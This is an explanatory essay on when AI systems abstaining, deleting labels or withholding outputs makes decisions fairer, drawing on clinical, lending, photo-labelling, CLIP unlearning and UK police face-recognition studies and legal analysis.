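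Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans, and the generic AI turned the preference for women into one for men. Professionals followed the two systems equally often, but even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. A professional may therefore be a poor safeguard for an applicant from abroad, with or without a fair prediction. The experiment did not test an AI that abstained on some applicants and advised on others.

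### How people react to an abstention

Developers usually estimate the benefit of deferral from old records, by replacing the model's withheld answers with decisions that people made without AI. This assumes that knowing a model has abstained doesn't change how people decide. Experiments have contradicted that assumption, though the effect has not always been in the same direction.

In the wildlife experiment, Bondi and colleagues showed people some of the deferred photographs with no message and others with a note that the model had deferred. Accuracy was 58.4 percent without the note and 61.9 percent with it. The researchers suggest that people took the note as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder.

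Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less welcome effect among 259 hospital clinicians. Each clinician treated nine patients on paper, all with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them. The clinicians worked on the first three patients alone. For the other six, some saw all of a model's predictions, while the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to do harm. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

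| | No AI | Predictions shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have read it as "probably not", or paid more attention to the conditions with a visible prediction. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, although Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to test that difference.

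The study did not compare groups of patients, but if clinicians miss more treatments when the model defers, the group with more deferrals would be harmed most. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups need a treatment, and the model defers on 20 in one group and 40 in the other. If deferral makes clinicians miss an additional 11 percent of the treatments needed in those cases, that is about 2 extra missed treatments in the first group and 4 in the second, even if the clinicians are unbiased.

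The experiment favored abstention in one respect, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and 89 percent of the predictions they withheld were wrong. A real threshold also withholds many correct predictions, such as 17 of the 30 in the earlier photograph example, and clinicians would lose the benefit of those.

An abstention can also affect how people respond to the model's later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For about half the participants, the adviser said "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone got good advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53 percent of those who had seen abstentions switched to the recommended option on those last two decisions,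 compared with 38 percent of those who had not. Among everyone else, the figures were 68 percent with abstentions and 73 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

These participants were not professionals, and they rated their own expertise. But if confident loan officers react the same way, abstaining on the woman's application could make an officer more willing to follow the model on later applications. That would benefit the later applicants but not the woman, who would still have to wait for a decision.

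### Is an uncertainty threshold discrimination under the Equality Act?

The woman might ask whether the bank has broken the law. Sargeant and colleagues examine this under the Equality Act 2010, the main UK statute against discrimination. The Act covers services to the public, including loans, and protects nine characteristics, among them race, sex, age and disability.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic or a proxy effectively equivalent to one. With narrow exceptions, a defendant can't justify it. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold is probably not direct discrimination, because courts have generally required the proxy to correspond exactly to the characteristic, as with pregnancy and sex. A model's uncertainty depends on data quality, conflicting information in the file and how well the model fits, so many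 people outside the affected group will also have uncertain predictions.

They discuss a broader theory, under which an algorithm can discriminate directly if the outcome would have been different but for the protected characteristic. They accept the theory in principle but doubt that it applies to uncertainty, because group membership affects uncertainty only through things like sample size and missing records. They regard the question as open.

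Indirect discrimination is more plausible. It occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the defendant can't justify the rule. The bank's threshold applies to everyone, and on this analysis the disadvantage is the process itself, with a higher chance of manual review, a longer wait and more variation between officers. A claimant would therefore not have to show that the officers refuse more loans. The claim is stronger if the extra uncertainty comes from poor calibration within the group, because the bank could have corrected the calibration.

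The bank can still defend the threshold as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as reducing wrongful refusals. It would have to show that abstention serves that aim, which is true only if officers make fewer mistakes on these cases working alone than with the prediction. In the worked example, the bank could cite the rise in overall accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, but a claimant from group B could respond that accuracy for that group fell from 60 to 55 percent.

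Finally, the measure must be reasonably necessary, so it matters whether the bank could have achieved its aim with a less discriminatory alternative. Sargeant and colleagues name three:

- The bank could recalibrate the model within each group.
- It could set a different threshold for each group.
- It could show officers the uncertain prediction together with a warning.

The bank may answer that these alternatives are too slow or would not work, but it would need evidence. The second alternative is also legally risky because its threshold would depend on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Anyone it left worse off could try to claim direct discrimination, and proportionality is no defence to that claim.

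The cause of the uncertainty may also matter. In *From Estimation to Discrimination*, Sargeant separates irreducible randomness from gaps in knowledge caused by the developer's design choices. A bank that never collected enough data on recent immigrants will find it harder to argue that it had no alternative.

Public bodies, unlike private lenders, have a further duty to consider equality before they adopt a tool and while they use it. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased.

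Data protection law gives banks a reason to involve an officer. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK firms may make most decisions by algorithm alone if they tell people and let them contest the result and ask for a human to review it. These safeguards don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, so a bank can avoid them by involving an officer. The officer's decisions may then create the disadvantage that the Equality Act prohibits.

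These legal arguments are not settled law. Sargeant and colleagues believe theirs is the first detailed analysis of such thresholds under UK law, and they cite no judgment about one. Edwin Coe's *Uber's Artificial intelligence vs the Equality Act 2010* describes a related claim that two unions filed at the Central London Employment Tribunal over Uber's face recognition checks. The unions allege indirect discrimination by an algorithm, but the dispute is about identifying drivers, not about a model that abstains.

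### Showing the prediction with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues prefer the third alternative, which they call selective friction. The officer always sees the prediction, and a yellow flag appears when the model is uncertain. The woman's file would read "low risk", with a flag. She would stay on the same track as everyone else, and the officer would keep whatever information the prediction contains. For these reasons, they think friction is more likely than abstention to count as proportionate.

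The result depends on what the officer does with the flagged prediction.

| Model's uncertain prediction | Officer's decision | How it can go right | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Refuses the loan | The officer checks the file and finds the same problem | The officer ignores the flag and passes on the model's error |
| Low risk | Refuses the loan | The officer knows something the model doesn't | The officer acts on prejudice, or on a dislike of uncertain predictions |
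| Low risk | Grants the loan | The officer confirms the prediction from other information | The officer approves without thinking, and the applicant later defaults |
| High risk | Grants the loan | The officer sees that the model had too little data on someone like this | The officer makes exceptions mainly for people from favoured groups |

The fourth row is the main hope for under-represented applicants, but Sargeant and colleagues advise against expecting much from it. They cite evidence on overrides from Angelova and colleagues, which is weaker support than they suggest because it concerns bail rather than lending. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about the second row, where the model was leaning towards a loan and the warning gives a biased officer a respectable reason to refuse. If officers do this more often with some groups, as the Kentucky judges did without any flag, friction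 harms the people it was meant to protect. A bank whose flags had this effect could then itself fail the proportionality test.

Abstention doesn't remove this danger, since an officer who sees no prediction is just as free to refuse. The flag also creates a risk that officers will treat "uncertain" as "unreliable applicant". If there are too many flags, officers stop noticing them instead. Courts have some experience with such warnings. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing only with written warnings about the tool's limits. Critics doubted that the warnings would make judges more sceptical, because judges have little means of evaluating such a tool and the score they have seen still influences them.

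The wildlife experiment compared the two designs almost directly, and abstention did better. People were right 61.9 percent of the time when they learned only that the model had deferred. The published averages imply that they were right about 59 percent of the time when they also saw its prediction, hardly more than with no message. People and the model found the same photographs difficult, so people were least sure, and most easily swayed, where the model was wrong. Showing the prediction without the deferral note lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs the model had misclassified and raised it by only 5.1 points on the others.

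Bondi and colleagues don't expect this result to hold for every task, and a loan file contains much more to check than a photograph. But the result means the legally safer design may produce worse decisions, a possibility Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment most relevant to the objection, which they also name, would test whether uncertainty flags lead to different override rates for different demographic groups.

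A bank could collect some of this evidence itself. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording how uncertain the model was, whether a flag appeared, and whether the officer agreed and why. A bank whose model abstains would also need to store the predictions that its officers don't see. Suppose the records show that officers refuse 10 percent of flagged "low risk" applicants from group A and 25 percent of those from group B. The gap would not prove bias, because the officers might have found real problems in the files, and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But if the bank assigns applications to officers at random, it can estimate the missing outcomes much as Angelova and colleagues did for the judges.

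## What happens to a model's errors when a label is deleted?

When developers delete a label, the user gets the next label in the ranking or none, and no person takes over the case, as a loan officer or a doctor can when a model abstains. The best-known deletion, in Google Photos, began in 2015, and outsiders still can't tell what happened to the errors inside the model.

### Google Photos from 2015 to 2026

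On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, noticed that Google Photos had started sorting his pictures by what they showed. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) reports that the app had correctly identified his brother's graduation but had filed pictures of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, under "gorillas". Google apologised and had removed the tag by 2 July, according to The New Daily's *Google app tags black people as ‘gorillas’* (2015).

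The company presented this as a first step. In the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, the Google executive Yonatan Zunger promised longer-term work on which words the app should use cautiously when labelling photos of people, and on how well it recognises dark-skinned faces.

In 2018, WIRED tested whether the app could find primates, and Đuđić Kalinin's *There, I fixed it* describes that test. The New York Times repeated the test in May 2023 with 44 images, and PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* gives the results.

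| Search term | WIRED, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla, chimpanzee, monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon, orangutan | Found | Nothing |
| Other animals | Many species found | Cats and kangaroos found |

Google told WIRED that it had blocked "gorilla" since 2015 and "chimpanzee" and "monkey" more recently. By 2023 the block apparently covered the remaining primates too. A spokesman said that year that Google prevented Google Photos from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's Photos app had a similar gap, returning results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, such as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

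Google has changed Google Photos search since the 2023 tests. In September 2024, it let users search in everyday language and began offering Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini models. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, mentions complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a monkey at the zoo, but users had the same trouble with many ordinary searches. Google Photos still seems to block some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user who got no results for "weed" or "cannabis", even in the classic search without Gemini, while "hemp" brought up the expected pictures. These reports don't show whether a search for "gorilla" works today.

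Most obviously, users could no longer search for their own pictures of apes and monkeys. WIRED also found that searches for "black man" or "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs of people, so users couldn't search by race either. Less obviously, the app lost feedback, because users can't correct a tag that it never shows. In 2015, they could remove a wrong tag, which was supposed to help the app improve.

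For the same reason, outsiders can't check whether Google kept its promise about dark-skinned faces. Google may have retrained the model so that it no longer confuses people with apes. It may also have left the model alone and filtered its output, in which case the same photographs could still get their highest score for the hidden label. A search for that label would return no results in either case.

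### Where the predictions go

Take a classifier that gives each picture exactly one label. For one photograph, its scores are 0.50 for "wolf", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.20 for "fox". If the developers delete "wolf", the two remaining scores add up to only 0.50, and the software may rescale them so that they add up to 1:

new score = old score / (1 − score of the deleted label).

Deleting "wolf" raises the score for "dog" from 0.30 to 0.60 (0.30/0.50) and the score for "fox" from 0.20 to 0.40. The model has no new information about the picture, and "dog" still scores one and a half times as high as "fox". Suppose the system shows a label only if its score is at least 0.55. Before the deletion, no label reached 0.55, so the user saw "unsure". Now "dog" passes, and the user sees a label that originally scored 0.30.

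Whether this happens depends on when the developers delete the label. A softmax classifier computes its probabilities from a list of raw scores, so removing "wolf" from that list rescales the remaining probabilities. If the developers instead filter the finished probabilities, "dog" stays at 0.30 and the user still sees "unsure".

The rescaled 0.60 is the probability that the picture shows a dog if it doesn't show a wolf. It is accurate for a collection without wolves and too high for any other. If the original scores were calibrated, then out of 100 pictures with these scores, 50 would show wolves, 30 would show dogs and 20 would show foxes.

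| Rule | Label shown | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, no threshold | "Wolf" for all 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All labels, threshold of 0.55 | None | 0 | 0 |
| "Wolf" deleted, scores rescaled, threshold of 0.55 | "Dog" for all 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Abstain whenever "wolf" would have won | None | 0 | 0 |

With the threshold, users saw no errors before the deletion and 70 after it. Rescaling also discards the deleted label's score. If the scores had been 0.90 for "wolf", 0.06 for "dog" and 0.04 for the third label, "dog" would again come out at 0.60. If the model instead abstains whenever "wolf" would have scored highest, both pictures go untagged.

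Abstention is worse than deletion when the deleted label was wrong. Suppose a model ranks an offensive label first for a portrait and "person" second. Deleting the offensive label leaves "person", which is right. Abstention leaves the portrait with no tag, so it won't appear in any search that relies on tags. If the model makes this mistake mostly with Black people, mostly their pictures will be missing from those searches.

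Without a threshold, the effect on each group follows a simple rule. Deleting a label changes only the predictions that had that label. If a person's true label is still available, the prediction can go from wrong to right or from one wrong label to another, but never from right to wrong. If the true label is the deleted one, the prediction is wrong from then on. The change in a group's accuracy is therefore

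P(deleted label first, true label second | group) − P(deleted label first and right | group).

By this rule, deleting the label in Google Photos could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one for the people it had mislabelled, and the only right answers lost were for pictures of real apes. But the label that replaces a deleted one can also be offensive. Zunger said in 2015 that the app had labelled people of all races as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a photographer describes searching an iPhone for "dog" and finding a portrait of his late grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana. It was one of several pictures of her, and nobody has shown that the result was connected to Apple's missing primate labels.

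Photo apps also differ from the wolf example because they attach several tags to one picture. If each tag has an independent score, deleting one doesn't change the others, including broader tags for the same thing. In *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), an iPhone user reports that searching for "monkey" found nothing, while searching for "animals" found the monkey photos. Similarly, if such a system mistakes a person for an ape, deleting the "ape" tag could still leave that person tagged as an animal.

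*Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, by Kayser-Bril, reports errors of this kind. In a picture of cartoon characters, Apple's software labelled the characters with darker skin "Animal" as well as "People". Google Vision, an online labelling service, added "Mammal" to the same picture but not to a version with lighter skin. These results don't show that the missing ape labels were the cause. Apple's software had also labelled a white colleague's children "Animal", and Google Vision is a separate product from Google Photos. Kayser-Bril concludes that nobody can identify the causes without an independent audit.

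The same article describes a milder remedy than deletion. In 2020, Google Vision labelled an infrared thermometer a "gun" when a dark-skinned hand held it, but a "tool" when the hand had a light overlay. Google kept the "gun" label and now shows it only when the software's confidence is very high. The software can still label pictures of actual guns correctly, but mistakes it makes with high confidence will also appear.

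### Deleting "young woman" from CLIP

Unlike outsiders in the Google case, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) could test a model before and after a deletion. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, they used three versions of CLIP to sort 19,962 celebrity photographs from CelebA into four groups. CLIP turns each photograph and each description, such as "a photo of a young woman", into a long list of numbers called an embedding, then picks the description whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's.

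The researchers deleted "young woman" by replacing the embedding of its description with zeros, so the model never chose that label. They call this prompt erasure. The table combines the changes they report with starting accuracies calculated from their averages and gaps.

| CLIP version | Young women | Old women | Young men | Old men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 98.8% → 0% | 25.8% → 97.0% | 92.4% → 93.3% | 45.4% → 45.4% |
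| ViT-B/16 | 97.2% → 0% | 30.3% → 96.1% | 86.7% → 87.4% | 54.2% → 54.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 97.3% → 0% | 36.5% → 97.7% | 82.7% → 83.3% | 59.9% → 59.9% |

Young women's accuracy necessarily fell to zero because their label had been deleted. Surprisingly, old women's accuracy rose by 61 to 71 points, while young men's rose by less than 1 point.

Haruna and colleagues attribute the direction of the errors to how the embeddings are arranged. They averaged the picture embeddings of each group in ViT-B/32 and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. The similarity was 0.945 between young and old women, but only 0.885 between young women and young men. Young and old men were also more alike (0.935) than old women and old men (0.878). The embeddings differ more by sex than by age, so when "young woman" is unavailable, the nearest description for a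 woman's picture is usually "old woman".

Similarity explains which label a young woman is likely to get, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy rose for old women. Similarity is symmetric, yet ViT-B/32 mislabelled about 1 percent of young women and 74 percent of old women. It also mislabelled more than half of the old men, so it seems to have had a general tendency to call people young.

### A correction for old women and a loss for young women

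Deleting a label changes only the predictions that had that label, so every old woman who gained a right answer was someone the model had previously called a young woman. ViT-B/32 had made that mistake with 71 percent of all old women, and those were nearly all of its errors on them. Old men gained nothing because the model had hardly ever called them young women. This suggests that old women gained because the deletion reversed a mistake the model was already making, whereas the researchers describe the results as bias moving from one group to another, with more than 60 points of young women's accuracy "transferred" to old women.

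The test set has 10,331 young women and 1,916 old women. In ViT-B/32, about 1,360 old women went from a wrong label to the right one, while about 10,200 young women went from the right label to a wrong one. Accuracy across all four groups fell from 82 to 38 percent.

The model also didn't become better at judging age. After the deletion, it had only one label for women, so it could label an old woman correctly without using her age. If nearly all of the young women now get the label "old woman", only about 15 percent of the people with that label are old women. The size of the original error is also somewhat uncertain, because CelebA records only whether a person is young. A woman of 45 may count as "old", and calling her young would hardly be a serious mistake.

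Haruna and colleagues measure the side effects with what they call a redistribution score, the average size of the accuracy change in the groups whose labels remain:

RS = (|change for young men| + |change for old women| + |change for old men|) / 3.

For prompt erasure in ViT-B/32, the score is (0.88 + 71.19 + 0.03) / 3, or 24.03, and a higher score counts as worse. But the formula uses absolute values, so a gain counts the same as a loss, and here all three changes are gains. The formula leaves out young women, the only group that loses accuracy. Their fall to zero appears under a separate measure, forget accuracy, where lower is better.

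The study's two other methods show how misleading the score can be. Prompt reweighting also removes the "young woman" description, but first mixes some of its embedding into the other three. The "refusal vector" method keeps all four descriptions and, despite its name, doesn't make the model refuse anything. It finds the direction that separates the average picture of a young woman from the average picture of everyone else, and removes that direction from all the embeddings. These are the results for ViT-B/32.

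| | Original model | Prompt erasure | Prompt reweighting | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 99% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Young men | 92% | 93% | 78% | 63% |
| Old women | 26% | 97% | 96% | 26% |
| Old men | 45% | 45% | 74% | 11% |
| Gap between best and worst group | 73 points | 97 points | 96 points | 53 points |
| Redistribution score | – | 24 | 38 | 21 |

The refusal vector gets the best redistribution score and the smallest gap, but it doesn't improve accuracy for any group. Accuracy falls by about 30 points or more for both groups of men, leaving old men at 11 percent. It falls by 34 points for young women and doesn't change for old women. The gap narrows because the model gets much worse for the groups on which it did well. Haruna and colleagues acknowledge that the method degrades the model, but they still recommend it over the other two when fairness is the main goal.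 A developer who read only the summary scores would also choose it.

Prompt reweighting is closer to what the term "redistribution" suggests. Old men gain 29 points and young men lose 14, although neither group's label was deleted. The rule about right answers doesn't apply here, because this method also changes the remaining descriptions.

Prompt erasure made the model less fair. The gap between the best and worst groups grew from 73 to 97 points, mainly because the score for young women fell to zero. Among the three groups whose labels remained, though, the gap narrowed from 67 to 52 points.

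### From deleting a label to unlearning a class

Haruna and colleagues describe their work as a study of machine unlearning, or removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Much of the interest in unlearning comes from privacy laws that give people a right to have their data erased. In class unlearning, developers try to remove a whole category, such as everyone in one demographic group.

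Prompt erasure removes much less than that. The researchers set out to "forget" test photographs, and they left CLIP's trained networks unchanged. Anyone with the model could restore the description "a photo of a young woman" and recover the original 98.8 percent. The study is therefore good evidence about output deletion but weak evidence about unlearning. Its advice to use prompt erasure where the law requires complete forgetting is hard to accept, because the method doesn't remove anyone's data from the model.

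Other unlearning methods change the trained network. Gradient ascent, for example, adjusts the network to do worse on the examples it should forget, and developers often combine it with further training on the examples they want to keep. Haruna and colleagues did not test such methods, and they leave open whether the same shifts would occur. The results could be worse for the remaining groups, because a change to the network can affect any prediction, including correct ones about people whose labels were kept.

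Related work on group-robust unlearning deals with erasure requests that come disproportionately from one group. All the labels remain, but the model may be left with too few examples of the group to perform well for its remaining members.

The effect also depends on which label is deleted. Haruna and colleagues deleted only the label of the largest group, which was also the group the model recognised best. If they had deleted "old woman" from ViT-B/32 instead, accuracy for young women could have risen by at most 1.2 points, because the model already labelled 98.8 percent of them correctly. The model would also have mislabelled the 26 percent of old women it had previously labelled correctly, and the redistribution score would not have included that loss.

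## When does withholding an output make a system fairer?

Withholding weak matches in a police face search can protect people whose photographs are on file, because a wrong match harms one of them and not the officer who wanted the answer. The loan applicant, the patient and the Google Photos user, by contrast, all wanted the answer that the system withheld.

### Who a false match harms

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, for instance from CCTV, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. Software scores each photograph for similarity to the picture, called the probe, and returns the best matches that reach a threshold. If no photograph reaches it, the search returns nothing, which is a form of abstention. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at any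 matches, which they must treat as leads to check, not as evidence.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) points out that a false match directly affects the person in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. Wilding and Booth describe such a case in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. In January 2026, police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton and held him for close to 10 hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Choudhury thought the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him.

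Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying officers had compared the pictures themselves. But they only looked at Choudhury because the software had returned his photograph. It was in the database because police had wrongfully arrested him in 2021, when he was the victim of an attack. Police have now taken a second photograph, which future searches could also match.

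### Error rates at different thresholds

The laboratory tested the police software, made by the German company Cognitec, with pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between women and men from three ethnic groups. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914, where any match was therefore false. The last four columns of the table show how often these 3,914 searches returned a match, by the volunteer's group.

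| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A higher threshold makes false matches rarer for every group, but at first it makes them more unequal in relative terms. At a threshold of 0.70, a search for a Black woman was about five times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white woman (71.6 against 14.9 percent). At 0.80, it was about 100 times as likely (9.9 against 0.1 percent), but the gap had shrunk from 57 percentage points to 10. The percentage-point gap matters more to the people in the database, because it reflects how many of them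 come under suspicion. At 0.85, the remaining differences between groups were not statistically significant.

A threshold can also be too high. At 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found only 87 percent of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 91 percent of the white and 98 percent of the Asian volunteers. The inequality had moved from false matches to missed ones. At 0.85, the software found about 97 percent of both the Black and the white volunteers, and 99 percent of the Asian volunteers.

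These rates depend on who is in the probe, and the person returned usually but not always belongs to the same group, so the laboratory also counted the people returned. It weighted the searches to match police arrests, in which about 69 percent of people are white men and 1 percent are Black women. At a threshold of 0.70, white men made up 29 percent of the top false matches and Black women 9 percent. The real proportions would differ, because the custody photographs on the police database aren't divided equally between the groups. The laboratory also found that whom police search for can affect the balance more than the software's bias does.

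### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the laboratory's report became public. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes the response, drawing on internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. According to the documents, this significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. But forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the decision the following month.

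POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counts 252,798 such searches in 2024, or about 21,000 a month. At that rate, the higher threshold would have removed the possible matches from nearly 9,000 searches a month. The published figures don't show how many of those matches were right. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 reduced the share of people correctly found by 2.4 percentage points and removed almost all the false matches. Police probably lost more right matches than that, because the volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, while a blurred CCTV image can lower the score of a right match. The council could have measured the loss by checking how many earlier leads with scores between the two thresholds had identified the right person.

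The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office does say that, at the setting police use, the software finds over 99 percent of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least a tenth of searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned someone. The Home Office says this bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

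Its main defence is that people check every match. Reliable checks would make the higher threshold less important, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Choudhury was arrested two months later. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, that some acted without enough further checks, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on the results. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises these findings from the Guardian's account. A higher threshold protects people even when an officer is careless, because the officer never sees the weak match.

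Outsiders had no chance to object to the reversal. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complains that nobody had told it about the bias despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The minister Sarah Jones (2026) said in a written answer, *Police*, that the Home Office received the first findings in March 2024 and ministers learned of them that October. Police had already tried and abandoned a setting at which significant bias was negligible when her colleague Lord Hanson (2025), in *Biometrics*, told Parliament that testing helps to ensure that they use such settings.

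### The replacement software

A better algorithm could reduce false matches without losing correct ones. The police version of Cognitec's software dates from 2020, and the company has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested that one too. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of thresholds, it found everyone who was in the database and returned no false matches for any group.

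With the old software, by contrast, none of the five thresholds in the table avoided both kinds of error. When the right person was in the database, the software ranked that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But the wrong people's scores were sometimes as high as the right people's, so it could not reliably detect when the person in the probe was missing from the database.

The new algorithm was due for testing in police work early in 2026. That March, Jones told Parliament that the test would take place "in the coming months" and that any decision to roll it out would depend on the results. She also said that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, without guidance from the Home Office. In November, the inspectors found that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often, which suggests that police were using the old one. Until they replace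 it, a higher threshold is the quickest protection available, though it means some searches will miss the right person.

### Predictions that depend on chance

A prediction can be unfair because it depends on which people happened to be in the training data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied this by repeatedly drawing random samples from the same training data, training a model on each, and comparing the models' predictions for the same person. The models all agreed about some people but split almost evenly on others, who could have received the opposite prediction if the developer had drawn a slightly different sample.

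They measure this with self-consistency, which is the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about a person. If B₀ of B models predict the label 0 and B₁ predict the label 1, it is

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Suppose a developer trains 100 models. If they all agree about a defendant, the defendant's self-consistency is 1. If 50 predict reoffending and 50 do not, it is 1 − 5,000/9,900, or about 0.49. Cooper and colleagues' method gives the majority's prediction when self-consistency reaches a chosen minimum, and abstains otherwise. With a minimum of 0.75, at least 86 of the 100 models must agree for the method to give a prediction.

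Requiring a minimum self-consistency can withhold many answers. On the COMPAS records of reoffending, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the models were close to an even split. A minimum of 0.75 would leave at least about half of the defendants without a prediction. Cooper and colleagues also describe how to withhold fewer predictions by replacing each model with a group of models that vote. These votes change less from sample to sample, so more people reach the minimum and get a prediction.

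The argument for abstaining on arbitrary predictions is that a court has no good reason to treat similar defendants differently because of a random draw. Cooper and colleagues also found that on most standard fairness datasets, once they accounted for arbitrary predictions, error rates were already close to equal between groups before applying any method to make the models fairer. Some of the unfairness researchers have tried to correct may therefore be instability in the models' predictions.

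Agreement doesn't make a prediction right, however. All the samples come from the same training data, so if the data contain a misleading clue, most of the models will learn it. A hundred models trained on CelebA could agree that a blond man isn't blond. The method reduces unfairness from chance but does nothing about an error that every model makes. It can also withhold more answers from one group than another, if arbitrary predictions are more common for that group. A judge who decides a withheld case may be just as inconsistent as the models, although the defendant can ask the judge for reasons.

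### Labels that no photograph can support

Retraining can make a prediction more stable or more accurate only if the input contains the information needed to determine the label. If it doesn't, deleting the output may be the right remedy. The label that Google deleted from Google Photos was correct for real gorillas, but in the following cases, the companies and researchers doubted the labels themselves.

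In February 2020, Google told developers that Cloud Vision, its image-labelling service, would label people as "person" instead of "man" or "woman". It said that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance, and cited its own principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias. Under the previous section's rule for deleted labels, this is a favourable case because "person" is correct for everyone. The change also protects transgender and non-binary people from a label the service has no sound basis for giving. However, the new label is less detailed, which makes it harder, for example, to search a large archive for pictures of women in engineering.

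Deleting the two labels doesn't remove bias from the others. A service that never uses the word "woman" can still label women's appearance more often than men's. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, gave commercial labelling services, including Google's, photographs of members of the US Congress. Pictures of the women received three times as many labels about physical appearance as pictures of the men.

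Microsoft removed more in June 2022, when it announced that its face analysis service would no longer estimate people's emotions, or attributes such as gender, age, hair and makeup. For emotions, it cited the lack of scientific agreement on what an emotion is and the difficulty of making inferences from faces that hold across regions and groups. It also warned that such labels could lead to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. The case for removal is strongest for emotions, because if people who feel the same thing don't make the same face, a more accurate model of faces won't solve the problem.

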